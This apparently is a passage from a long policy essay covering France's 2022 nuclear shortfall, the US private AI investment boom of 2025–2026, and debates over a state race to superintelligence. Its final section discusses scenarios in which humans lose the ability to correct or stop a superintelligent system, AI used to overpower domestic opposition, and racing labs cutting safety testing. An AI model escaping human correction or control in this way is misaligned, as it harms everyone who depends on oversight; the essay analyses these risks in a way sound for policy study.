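Nuclear output in 2022 was the lowest since 1988, and France imported more electricity than it exported for the first time since 1980. The shortfall came as Russia was cutting off gas supplies to Europe after invading Ukraine. In August the price of French electricity for delivery the following year passed €1,000 per megawatt-hour, about twenty times the normal price. EDF had to buy power at crisis prices to supply its customers, while the government held down what many of them paid. EDF lost €17.9 billion that year, and in 2023 the state, which already owned most of the company, bought the rest. France avoided blackouts, partly because the winter was mild and consumption was lower.

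Uniformity was only part of the cause. EDF and the regulator concluded that the layout of the pipes mattered most, because hot and cold water could settle in layers and strain the metal. The most vulnerable reactors were the N4 and P'4 series, in which French engineers had moved furthest from the Westinghouse design. The N4s had already suffered a large leak in 1998, when another poor arrangement of hot and cold pipes strained the metal. The older 900 MW reactors had a different layout and were much less affected. A completely uniform fleet with the faulty pipes might have had to shut down entirely.

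Shared designs also helped with the repairs, since EDF could develop one method and use it on many reactors. By 2024 output was back to its 2021 level, and EDF forecast 350 to 370 TWh for 2026. The practical answer to common-mode failure is probably to build a few well-tested designs, each in large numbers, with enough spare capacity to cover the loss of any one design. France had roughly this by accident, but in 2022 too many of its other reactors were closed for maintenance.

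France has found it harder to start building again. Its next reactor, Flamanville 3, was supposed to take 54 months and cost €3.2 billion. It took 17 years and cost more than €23 billion, according to ITIF's *French Lessons* (2025). Mangeon and Roger attribute much of the trouble to skills the industry lost during the long gap in construction. In February 2026 the government nevertheless confirmed six more reactors, the first due in 2038, which the prime minister called a second Messmer plan. Its energy strategy again relies on a large rise in demand. In the grid operator's rapid decarbonisation scenario, consumption would grow from 450 TWh in 2025 to 580 TWh in 2035, after more than 20 years without growth.

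### France without the plan

Germany and Britain met the same growth in electricity demand mostly with fossil fuels, and France would probably have done so too without the Messmer plan. Generating France's 2025 nuclear output from coal would emit about 335 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, nearly as much as the country's total greenhouse gas emissions today. Gas would emit less than half of that, but relying on it would have left France badly exposed to the 2022 gas crisis. Nuclear output was low that year, but replacing it would still have taken about 560 TWh of gas, more than the country used for all purposes.

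A smaller nuclear programme might have been a better choice than either. With ten fewer reactors, France could still have met its own needs in most years, and EDF would have had less debt. The case for a smaller programme was strong in the 1980s, when fuel became cheap again, but it is weaker now that neighbouring countries buy the surplus instead of electricity from coal and gas. Messmer's government was trying to reduce oil imports, so the resulting cut in carbon emissions was luck.

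## The United States' bet on AI in 2025 and 2026

American companies are putting a larger share of national income into artificial intelligence than the government ever put into the atomic bomb or the Moon landing. President Trump describes the effort as a race the country has to win. But the government did not decide how much to spend, and private investors are supplying nearly all the money.

### The size of the bet

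Alphabet (which owns Google), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle are building most of the AI infrastructure. They expect to spend at least $800 billion on data centres, chips and other infrastructure in 2026, almost double the 2025 figure, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Boom or Bubble?* That is at least two and a half times the cost of the whole Apollo programme, adjusted for inflation. The same article cites a Brookings Institution projection that American investment in AI will pass $10 trillion between 2025 and 2032.

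| Programme | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, peak year | 0.4% |
| Apollo, peak year | 0.4% |
| The five largest AI builders, 2026 | about 2.5% |
| All US investment in AI, projected yearly average for 2025–2032 | 3.6% |

The AI figures include some ordinary computing and some data centres abroad, but correcting for that would not close the gap. The last new industry to take as large a share of the American economy was the railways in the late nineteenth century. AI's share is still far below the more than 40 percent of its economy that China invested during the Great Leap Forward.

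The investment strategist David Roche estimates in *The AI trade is too big not to fail* (Engelsberg Ideas, 2026) that the big builders and AI laboratories owe about $600 billion in long-term debt and leases. By his estimate, they have also committed another $2.4 trillion to renting data centres and buying chips, which does not appear on their balance sheets.

It is harder to say how much of the economy now depends on AI. Josh Bivens, chief economist of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the labour movement, estimated it in early 2026 in EPI's *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S.* The kinds of investment that AI affects added 0.76 percentage points to growth in the first half of 2025, compared with 0.4 in an average year before the pandemic, so the boom added about a third of a point. Rising share prices also led households to spend more. Adding the two effects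 and rounding up generously, Bivens put AI's contribution at nearly one point, when the whole economy was growing by a little over 2 percent a year. The share has probably risen since, because AI spending has nearly doubled.

Official growth figures subtract imported equipment because a chip made in Taiwan is not American output. Without that subtraction, Bloomberg gets a higher result, with growth of 3.1 percent in 2025 instead of 2.3 percent. The lower figure is therefore a better guide to what the economy would lose if the spending stopped.

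Share prices depend on AI much more than economic output does. Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, wrote in *Foreign Policy* in August 2026 that AI companies made up more than 40 percent of the American stock market's value by June and had produced 85 percent of the S&P 500's gains that year (published in Chinese as Huxiu's *哈佛大学教授：美国正在豪赌AI，但要是赌输了怎么办？*, 2026). Goldman Sachs attributes about half of the 2026 gains to the ten largest AI stocks. The two figures probably differ because Allison counts more companies.

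### What the government has contributed

One of Trump's first acts on returning to office in 2025 was an order to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", according to Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race*. In July the administration published its AI Action Plan and issued orders that sped up permits for data centres and promoted exports of American chips and models. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* criticises the plan for treating AI as a contest "with a single finish line and a single victor".

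The Genesis Mission of November 2025 is the nearest thing to a traditional government programme. It brings together 15 federal agencies, companies, universities and the Department of Energy's laboratories to use AI in scientific research, according to the White House website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*. On the same website, the White House declares that America is in a race for "Super Intelligence" and adds, "We intend to win it." Since September 2026 the administration has used "Super Intelligence" as its name for all AI, including tools that sort email, so the goal is broader than the phrase suggests.

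On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It relies on voluntary safeguards, testing by the companies and outside reviews, and imposes no new federal requirements, according to Basu's *Trump, Big AI go all-in together* (2026). In December six companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). These measures check how the companies build AI but do not include a review of whether the whole effort should continue.

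Direct federal spending on AI is small compared with private spending. In June 2026, Sarah Myers West, co-director of the AI Now Institute, gave the Senate Banking Committee her *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*. It lists $1 billion for AI in a budget law, federal land for data centres, and a $1 billion loan to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island that will power Microsoft's data centres. Myers West sees this support as the beginning of a bailout. The support certainly helps, but the two sums together are less than the five companies spend in a day.

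### Committed without deciding

The United States meets two of the four tests of an all-in commitment to AI: it has committed enough resources, and retreating would be costly. It fails the third because it lacks a clear goal, and the result is mixed on the fourth, which is whether the commitment deprives alternatives of resources.

Unlike a Moon landing, "winning" at AI has no obvious endpoint. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that the race has no finish line because AI develops continuously in many directions and competitors can copy each advance. This will make it hard for a country to know when to stop.

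Venture capital offers the clearest sign that AI is taking money from other things. AI start-ups received more than 80 percent of it worldwide in the first half of 2026, according to Allison. Myers West adds that heavy borrowing by AI firms makes credit scarcer for manufacturers and small businesses. Bivens found that American business investment outside AI-related categories was shrinking, but blamed tariffs, deportations and pressure on interest rates. Government policy can also weaken alternatives to AI. *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, an essay on American technology policy, warns that the country would be in real trouble if AGI disappointed after Washington had suppressed renewable energy.

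Retreat would be costly because about 60 percent of Americans own shares, often through a pension. Trump has also tied his reputation to the industry's, and Basu writes that neither could now disown a failure. Allison reports that Trump, the socialist senator Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, are looking for ways to make the government a major shareholder in AI companies. That would give the public a share of the profits, but also give every future administration a financial reason to keep the boom going.

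A country can commit itself to AI without deciding to. Each company sensibly weighs losing some money by building too many data centres against possibly losing its business by building too few. Rebecca Patterson, an economist at the Council on Foreign Relations, describes the leading laboratories' attitude to spending as "whatever it takes". Nobody in the process has to ask how much the whole country should risk. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026) argues that because private firms lead the field, commercial incentives will shape how the technology develops and how that affects national security.

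The companies have also helped to create the political case for the bet. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the industry has used the contest with China to argue for less regulation and closer ties with the military, both in newspaper advertisements and in congressional hearings. This argument serves the companies' interests, but it could still be correct. Von Braun also had an interest in the outcome in 1961, because he stood to build the Moon rocket, but he at least had to put his case to a president who then made a decision.

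Private investors have an advantage over a government programme because they can stop whenever they lose confidence, without having to persuade a president to break a promise. But they tend to lose confidence at the same time. A government can wind down a programme over several years and keep the useful parts, as the Atomic Energy Commission did with its research on aircraft reactors, whereas nobody is responsible for doing this with private investment in AI.

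### If the profits do not come

Allison calls all this America's "cosmic bet", a phrase that Ariel Levite and Athanasios Platias take up in an article for the Council for International Relations–Greece (CFIR). Allison asks whether a trustee would put so much of other people's money into one industry. Three groups nevertheless have strong reasons to continue. The companies see a chance to make the largest fortune in history. Treasury officials face a deficit of nearly 6 percent of GDP and see no way out of debt except a leap in productivity. *AI May Be the US Economy's Only Hope*, by the economist Allison Schrager, describes the same hope. Many national security officials believe that the first country to build AGI will gain a permanent advantage.

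If the leap in productivity does not happen, Allison expects a crash that could be worse than those of 2000 and 2008. It would disrupt plans for defence spending and damage the world's confidence in American power. In a July 2026 survey, 45 percent of fund managers named an AI bubble as the biggest danger to markets, up from 28 percent a month earlier.

The comparison with a trustee fits stock market investors better than it fits the country. An investor with over 40 percent of a portfolio in AI is badly exposed to a crash. A country that spends 3 or 4 percent of GDP on AI would lose a lot in a crash but would not be ruined, because it would still have the rest of its economy. The damage would depend mainly on how the crash spread.

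Myers West describes one way the bet could fail. AI companies invest in each other and buy from each other, and many of the deals depend on OpenAI. It has agreed to buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle, $250 billion from Microsoft and $38 billion from Amazon. If OpenAI's revenue fell short, it could not pay these suppliers, several of which have similar arrangements with each other. Competing companies that share a customer can all fail together, even if they look like parallel routes to the same goal, much as a dozen French reactors shut down in 2022 because they shared a pipe layout.

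AI revenue is growing quickly but is still far below what the industry needs to pay for its expansion, which the consultancy Bain estimated at $2 trillion in new revenue by 2030. In another Bain study, from June 2026, nearly 40 percent of companies said AI had cut their costs by much less than they expected. These findings don't show that the technology fails to work, but a company with a valuable product can still go bankrupt if it spent too much building it.

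In early 2026 American shares cost about 40 times companies' yearly earnings. Bivens estimated that if that ratio fell to 30, still slightly above its average for 1989 to 2019, households would lose a quarter of their $40 trillion in shares, or $10 trillion. People typically cut their spending by about two cents for every dollar they lose on shares, so spending would fall by $200 billion, or 0.65 percent of GDP. Bivens thinks a healthy economy could absorb that without a recession.

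Myers West is more pessimistic about both numbers, citing a loss of over $20 trillion and a cut in spending of 3.5 cents per dollar. The range between them is wide:

| Loss on shares | Cut of 2 cents per dollar | Cut of 3.5 cents per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| $10 trillion | 0.65% of GDP | 1.1% of GDP |
| $20 trillion | 1.3% of GDP | 2.3% of GDP |

For comparison, the American economy shrank by about 4 percent in the recession of 2007 to 2009. The table covers only household spending. AI investment would fall at the same time, though foreign chipmakers would bear part of that loss.

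The two also disagree about whether a crash would spread through the banks. Bivens found little sign that it would, because AI firms were paying for most of their building out of profits. Internet companies in the 1990s had mostly used shareholders' money, whereas the danger in 2008 came from debt secured on houses that were losing value. But Bivens's finding is becoming outdated. Big technology firms issued $121 billion of debt in 2025, and Morgan Stanley expects AI-related borrowing worldwide to pass $500 billion in 2026. A growing share comes through private funds and separate legal entities, making it hard to see who would take the losses. Myers West has the better case on this point, though the evidence so far consists of warnings, not defaults.

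### What a bust would leave behind

Defenders of the boom reply that investors have often lost fortunes on infrastructure that other people went on using. In 1873 the bank financing the Northern Pacific Railway failed and started a depression, but the line opened ten years later. Telecommunications companies laid far too much optical fibre in the late 1990s, and many went bankrupt, leaving cheap capacity that later carried online video. The economist Carlota Perez argued in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002) that new technologies usually arrive this way, with a bubble paying for the infrastructure and the wider benefits coming after the crash.

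Roche expects something similar for AI, with a financial crisis before full adoption. Bivens points out that AI could raise productivity a great deal without making much profit, because competition would pass the gains on to customers, which would be an excellent result for most people.

But AI equipment wears out much faster than railways or fibre. Companies write off their servers over about five or six years, and newer chips may make them uneconomic sooner. The buildings, power connections, models and engineers' skills would last longer, but an AI bust would still probably leave less behind for each dollar spent than the earlier busts did. What remained would not repay people who had lost their pensions, just as the lasting value of the railways did not make the depression that followed 1873 any less painful.

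### If AI succeeds too well for the economy

In February 2026 Citrini Research, a small investment-research firm, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a scenario in which AI does everything its makers promised and the economy collapses as a result. It is written as a memo from June 2028, when unemployment has passed 10 percent and American shares have lost more than a third of their value. Citrini said it was not a prediction, but shares in several companies it named fell on the next trading day.

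The scenario unfolds in steps:

1. AI agents become good enough to replace many office workers, and companies lay people off to raise profits.
2. Office workers earn and spend more than most, so sales fall across the economy.
3. Companies under pressure cut costs by buying more AI, which leads to more layoffs.
4. AI agents also find customers the cheapest deal every time, which wipes out the fees of software sellers, delivery apps and payment companies.
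5. Software companies default on their loans, and well-paid people who looked like safe borrowers struggle to pay their mortgages.

In the scenario's "ghost GDP", output keeps rising in the official statistics, but the income goes to the owners of computing power, who spend little of it. This is a clear example of a goal that succeeds too well, since the government gets the productivity it hoped for in a form that it cannot tax or redistribute fast enough. It would also spoil the Treasury's plan for the debt, because the United States raises far more from taxing wages than from taxing profits.

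Economists objected mainly to the third step. Frank Flight of the trading firm Citadel Securities replied within days that employers were advertising for more software engineers than a year earlier. He argued that if companies did rush to replace workers, the added demand would push up the price of computing until human workers were cheaper for many tasks. He also argued that higher productivity lowers prices, which leaves customers with more money for other things.

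Bivens had made the general argument against mass job loss shortly before. Whatever an economy produces is somebody's income. If the people who receive it spend it, they create work elsewhere, and if they save too much, the government can make up the difference with lower interest rates, tax credits and benefits. This is a good answer in principle, but Bivens also notes that the United States lacks strong programmes that pay out automatically when jobs disappear, so Congress would have to act quickly in the middle of a crisis. The Citrini spiral would happen only if the technology advanced quickly and the government responded slowly, and a slow response is plausible.

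The labour market in late 2026 gives some support to both sides. The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend predicts, according to a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that Axios described in *1m+ missing jobs* (2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from companies not hiring rather than from layoffs, and the report lists AI as a possible cause. AI cannot have been the main cause at first, because the decline began when it could do very little office work without help.

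Workers' share of national income has also fallen. Pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of it in the third quarter of 2026, and the year is likely to be the first below half since records began in 1929, according to the International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). The share had been falling slowly for decades before AI. But Bivens found workers gaining ground as recently as 2024 and 2025, when they won back about two of the five percentage points of corporate income that profits had gained after the pandemic. The newest figure is a bad sign for workers, but one year of data is weak evidence about the cause.

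Productivity is the better test, because if AI were replacing workers on a large scale, each remaining hour of work would produce much more. Output per hour rose by 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and that growth was at the low end of its range over the past two years. A spiral like Citrini's had not begun by then.

Forecasts of AI's economic effects differ widely. Bivens compares a forecast by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add 0.15 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade, with a Goldman Sachs forecast of 1.5 points. American productivity growth has swung by as much as the higher figure before, most recently in the late 1990s, which were good years for workers. McKinsey expects AI to displace between 6 million and 16 million American workers over ten years. Even the higher number is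 less than American employers lay off in an ordinary year, though displacement would still be hard on workers if the jobs they trained for did not come back. All these forecasts assume that AI will continue to replace only particular tasks. If it came to do nearly everything better than people, as superintelligence would, past recoveries would be a poor guide, because displaced workers have always moved to work that machines could not do.

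### China's cheaper and wider bets

China also prioritizes AI, but has put much less money into frontier AI. According to Allison, its three biggest technology companies, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, spent about a tenth as much on AI in 2025 as their American counterparts. Allison also sees no evidence of a secret Chinese Manhattan Project. The government's "AI Plus" campaign mostly promotes the use of AI in factories, public services and research.

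Chinese companies also give away many of their models for anyone to download and run. Roche estimates that Chinese models reach about 90 percent of American performance and often cost users 10 to 20 percent as much. In the summer of 2026, the Chinese firm DeepSeek charged even less, about 28 cents for an amount of output that cost $25 from a leading American model with similar programming ability. Most businesses do not need the best model, so cheap competition makes it harder for the American companies to earn back what they are spending. Allison states that Chinese models already handle nearly two-thirds of the world's AI use, measured by the amount of text they process. That figure looks too high, because the usual rankings cover developers who buy through online marketplaces and leave out most people who use ChatGPT directly.

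China is backing AI alongside several other industries, including batteries, electric vehicles, robotics, shipbuilding, aerospace and biotechnology. CFIR compares this to an investor's portfolio, in which one failure does not ruin the rest, and contrasts it with the United States, which it says has bet mostly on AI. It also points out that heavy industry moves more slowly than software. AI may help to design a better submarine, but building the shipyard still takes decades.

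The same paper acknowledges that China's method has its own costs, including wasted investment, too many factories and political rigidity. Some of China's restraint is also not a choice, since American export controls have kept the best chips out of the country. Following a leader is also cheaper than leading, and if American firms stopped advancing the frontier, Chinese firms would have less to follow. Still, China's approach to AI is very different from its steel campaign of 1958, which put a harvest at risk.

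According to JPMorganChase, the United States is betting that the most capable AI will bring a lasting strategic advantage, while China expects to gain more by spreading AI through industry and getting other countries to adopt it. The American bet depends on a lasting lead. In October 2026 Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, put the lead at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). Earlier that year, the Asia Society had estimated it at two to three months, down from more than twelve.

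### A strategy for more than one future

With Tal Feldman, Sullivan has argued that governments are choosing AI strategies on the basis of assumptions they have not examined. Their essay, reprinted as Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), identifies three questions on which informed people disagree. The answers point to quite different policies:

| Question | If yes | If no |
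|---|---|---|
| Is AI heading for superintelligence? | Getting there first could matter more than anything else the country does | Spreading useful AI through the economy matters more |
| Are breakthroughs hard to copy? | A lead lasts and is worth paying for | Whoever pays for the lead is also paying for its rivals' progress |
| Is China determined to win at the frontier? | Slowing down could cost the lead | The United States may be racing mostly against itself |

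Three yes-or-no questions give eight possible futures. Betting everything on the frontier is clearly right in only one of them, where all three answers are yes, and even there only if the builders can control what they build. The bet therefore needs several things to be true at once, although this doesn't prove it wrong, because the eight futures are not equally likely. The Manhattan Project rested on a single such assumption, that Germany was racing to build a bomb, which turned out to be false.

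Supporters of an all-out effort answer that hedging would give the lead away. American Global Strategies (2026), a consultancy, holds that national power now depends on winning the AI race. Trump said in July 2026 that whoever wins it "is probably going to win, period", as quoted in GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026). A six-month lead is small enough to lose by diverting some engineers and chips to other work. The logic of bold play applies if the first country to build superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage, because coming second with a well-balanced economy is then worth very little.

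The argument is weaker because companies, not the government, are paying for the frontier, so the government can hedge without taking much away from them. If it spent Apollo's peak share of GDP on other things, that would be about 15 percent of what the five largest builders are spending on AI. The money could pay for power lines, battery factories, research in other fields, and benefits that start automatically when unemployment rises. Those benefits would help both after a crash and in the future Citrini describes. AI companies would face some extra competition for electricians and power equipment, but they would also gain from a bigger grid, since many of their projects are late. The Financial Times found in April 2026 that 40 percent of the data centres planned for the year were behind schedule.

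## Proposals for a state race to superintelligence

In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China proposed a government programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to build AGI before any rival. Supporters of such a race and many of its fiercest opponents expect AI to overtake people at nearly everything, perhaps within a few years, and to upset the balance of power, but they disagree about how governments should respond.

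### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case in June 2024, in Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project*. It rests on four claims:

1. Superintelligence is only a few years away.
2. The first state to have it will gain a decisive strategic advantage over every rival.
3. A rival, which in practice means China, will not stop.
4. The United States must therefore get there first, and only its government can manage the job.

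Aschenbrenner expected AI agents to automate much of software engineering by 2027 or 2028. AI systems would then take over AI research and make ten years of progress in one year. This feedback loop, often called an intelligence explosion, would be under way by 2028 or 2029 and lead to superintelligence by 2030.

The military claim follows from that speed, because if one year of research produces ten years of progress, a country a few months behind is effectively several years behind. Aschenbrenner thought superintelligence would probably make the whole American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, through superhuman hacking, new biological weapons and drone swarms that could destroy nuclear forces before anyone launched them.

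Aschenbrenner forecast that China's government would notice what was happening and start a formidable effort of its own, and that it might also steal the American one. A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) centres its argument on espionage and describes all the leading American laboratories as "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has spies in them.

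Aschenbrenner argued that the state has to take charge because a start-up cannot keep out a great power's spies, and competing companies will not slow down together when a test gives a worrying result. He also argued that no chief executive should have sole command of what may be the most powerful weapon in the world. In his plan, the laboratories would merge, more or less voluntarily, into a joint venture that worked for the Pentagon much as Boeing does. Allied democracies would join it, and other countries would share the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own projects.

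The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 commissioners approved, put an AGI programme first among its 32 recommendations. It asked Congress to fund AI and data-centre companies through multiyear contracts. It also wanted AI equipment to have the Pentagon's top priority rating, which obliges suppliers to fill an order before anyone else's. The Commission defined AGI as systems that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to what most people call superintelligence. The report describes the United States and China as "neck and neck", according to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, but that phrase refers to important new technologies in general, so it is not evidence that China is racing to AGI.

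Aschenbrenner mainly predicted that some kind of government project would exist by 2027 or 2028, whether or not anyone liked it. As of December 2026, the laboratories are still separate companies and have signed only a voluntary accord with the government. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* finds his premises believable but disputes that they must lead to a state takeover. A government can treat a technology as vital to its security and still leave private firms to build it.

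### What a national project could build

*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates how much computing power such a project could gather. It assumes that the US government would pool the country's AI chips and spend as large a share of GDP as NASA did at its peak, about $244 billion a year. Under those assumptions, the project could train a single model with about 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations by the end of 2027. That is 10,000 times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-4, and about 500 times as many as any developer had used by mid-2025.

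The project would need the equivalent of 27 million Nvidia H100 chips, drawing 7.4 gigawatts, which is more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho thought the new gas power stations already planned for 2027 could supply this power. On the existing trend, companies would have reached this scale about two years later.

The five largest private builders alone now spend over three times what Berg and Ho imagined the state spending. A national project would therefore add little by paying for chips and more by pooling them. Berg and Ho estimated that pooling alone would give the largest project four or five times as much computing power, which is worth about a year of progress at the usual rate. If the American lead is six months, as Jake Sullivan estimated, an extra year would triple it.

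More chips would not speed up everything, because developers run many smaller experiments before a very large training run, and these take time however much computing is available. A government might also wait for a crisis over Taiwan before starting such a project. Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, and a war there would cut off the supply.

### The Manhattan trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the case for racing to superintelligence defeats itself. It accepts its premises for the sake of argument, namely that superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care most about survival.

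Their first conclusion is that a race could start a war. A superintelligence can give a decisive advantage only if it can disable a rival's nuclear weapons, because otherwise the rival can retaliate. A Chinese or Russian government that expected this of an American project would see it as a threat to its country's existence. It would have good reason to attack data centres and chip factories with computer viruses or conventional missiles before the project was finished, gambling that the United States would not answer a limited attack with nuclear war.

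Katzke and Futerman see three ways the United States might avoid an attack by its rivals, and none supports racing. Rivals might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then they would not be racing, and the United States would not need to race either. Secrecy might work, but data centres that use as much power as a large city are hard to hide. Or rivals might hold back because they expect to win, but in a race that close, the United States would not have enough of a lead to slow down for safety. China could also erase the American lead by stealing the work, and if it cannot, an attack may be its only remaining option.

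The next danger is loss of control, in which humans can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is in general, but they argue that the race's premise makes it more likely. A decisive advantage requires a sudden leap in ability, since gradual improvement would give rivals time to catch up or interfere. A sudden leap is the hardest case for safety researchers, because methods that worked on one model may fail on a far more capable one, and there would be little time to find new ones. Losing control of the resulting system would be especially dangerous, since it could defeat the armed forces of a great power.

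Even if the United States avoided war and kept control, the project could damage American democracy. A system that could overpower foreign armies could also overpower opponents at home, and only a few people would command it. Aschenbrenner trusts the checks that have restrained the government for centuries, such as generals who refuse illegal orders. But such refusals work because an order needs many people to carry it out, and AI could replace most of them.

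Aschenbrenner answers that private development is worse, because a chief executive with the same power would face fewer checks. Under his proposal, the Senate would confirm the project's main officials to guard against abuse. His argument is a good one against leaving superintelligence to companies, but it does less to justify a race, because speed and secrecy make it harder for Congress and the courts to monitor the officials.

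### Would anyone attack a data centre?

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, the political scientist Matthew Rendall and the philosophers Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) share most of these fears but doubt that a planned attack is likely soon. They point out that nobody has seen a superintelligence, and many leaders will dismiss it as science fiction. It is hard to imagine China or the United States starting a war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. A cyberattack would be less risky but might not work.

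This doubt has some historical support. The United States never threatened war to stop the Soviet atomic bomb, even while it had a nuclear monopoly. But Rendall and colleagues also point to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when American leaders risked nuclear war to stop a change in the balance of power. They think an attack would become much more likely if one side's AI were visibly improving itself rapidly.

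A race could also lead to war without any such plan. Leaders who feared having too little time to react might let AI systems decide when to launch nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system set a precedent for automating that decision. A country's AI capability is harder to measure than its missile stockpile, so in a crisis each side might overestimate its own strength and expect to win. An AI race would also make a conflict over Taiwan more dangerous. These routes to war seem more likely than a deliberate strike on a data centre, because they require only the kinds of mistakes governments have often made.

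### Two different games

Supporters of racing often grant that everyone would be better off if nobody raced, but say that no country can afford to hold back. In game theory this is a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman reply that the situation is a trust dilemma, and they illustrate it with these payoffs, where a higher number is better:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States holds back** | 10 for each | US 0, China 2 |
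| **The United States races** | US 2, China 0 | 1 for each |

If China races, the United States does better by racing too, with a payoff of 1 rather than 0. But if China holds back, the United States does far better by also holding back, with a payoff of 10 rather than 2. Both countries can therefore settle on restraint, which neither then has a reason to break. They can also settle on racing if each expects the other to race.

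The temptation to race is stronger in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose racing against a restrained rival were worth 12 instead of 2. Each country would then do better by racing whatever the other did, and both would end up with 1 instead of the 10 they could have had if both had held back. An agreement would need penalties as well as inspectors, because a country that was sure its rival was complying would still gain by cheating. Katzke and Futerman think 2 is closer to the truth than 12, since the winner of a race would still face war, loss of control and the collapse of its own institutions.

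On their numbers, holding back is the better choice even for a side that has little trust in the other. If p is the chance that the other side holds back, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so holding back is better whenever p is above one in nine.

That result depends heavily on the payoff of 0 for a country that holds back while its rival races, which is only one point worse than the payoff for a mutual race. A government might consider being at a rival's mercy a catastrophe, and Katzke and Futerman themselves assume that states do. If the 0 becomes −50, restraint is the better choice only when the other side is more than 86 percent likely to hold back too. A mutual race might also end in defeat or extinction, so its payoff should probably be lower as well, which would bring that threshold back down. The table shows that restraint can be stable, but not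 how much inspection it would take.

Another of their examples shows why a government might race even if it took the risk of extinction seriously. Suppose American leaders see a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence they build. If they don't build one, they see a 20 percent chance that China will build one and either lose control of it or use it to dominate the United States. A government that cares only about its own country's survival would go ahead, accepting a 10 percent risk of disaster for everyone on Earth. An agreement could reverse that decision by cutting the 20 percent risk to below 10 percent.

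### How a race wears away safety

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), modelled how much safety competing teams would give up to win. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

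A team values winning safely at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team does not mind who wins safely, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

In one example, two teams know each other's capability, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the follower can win by choosing just under 0.4, for an expected value of about 0.4. Letting the leader win is worth only 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3, so the follower cuts its precautions and overtakes. To prevent this, the leader has to lower its own safety to 0.4. The follower would then have to go below 0.2 to win, which is worth no more to it than losing. It therefore stops trying, and the leader wins with a 60 percent chance of disaster.

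In general the leader can afford a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. The chance of disaster is then:

| Enmity | Lead of 0.1 | Lead of 0.2 | Lead of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 60% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 20% | 0% |

Both sides of the debate can use this table. Aschenbrenner wants a large lead so that the United States can "spend" some of it on safety, and in the model a larger lead does make the winner more careful. But halving the enmity reduces the danger exactly as much as doubling the lead. A national project that announced its aim of dominating China would increase both the lead and the enmity, and if it doubled both, the risk would not change.

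The model does not allow teams to stop, make an agreement or share safety research, and it assumes that somebody always builds the AI. Its percentages are not based on real laboratories. But it does explain why a careful leading team might take risks it would never take without rivals.

Companies already behave somewhat like this, and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage gives examples in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Companies used to hold new models back for months before release, but by 2025 outside testers often had only days or weeks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all stated in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did. Brundage accepts that testing times shrank partly because testing had become more practised, but notes that companies were also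 releasing models with faults they could easily have found.

### Nuclear weapons and the decisive advantage

In the same collection, James Fearon, a political scientist who studies the causes of war, disputes the claim that the first country to build superintelligence could dominate the rest. He argues that AI is unlikely to free any country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with its enemies', but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Even a country that AI had made enormously rich could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

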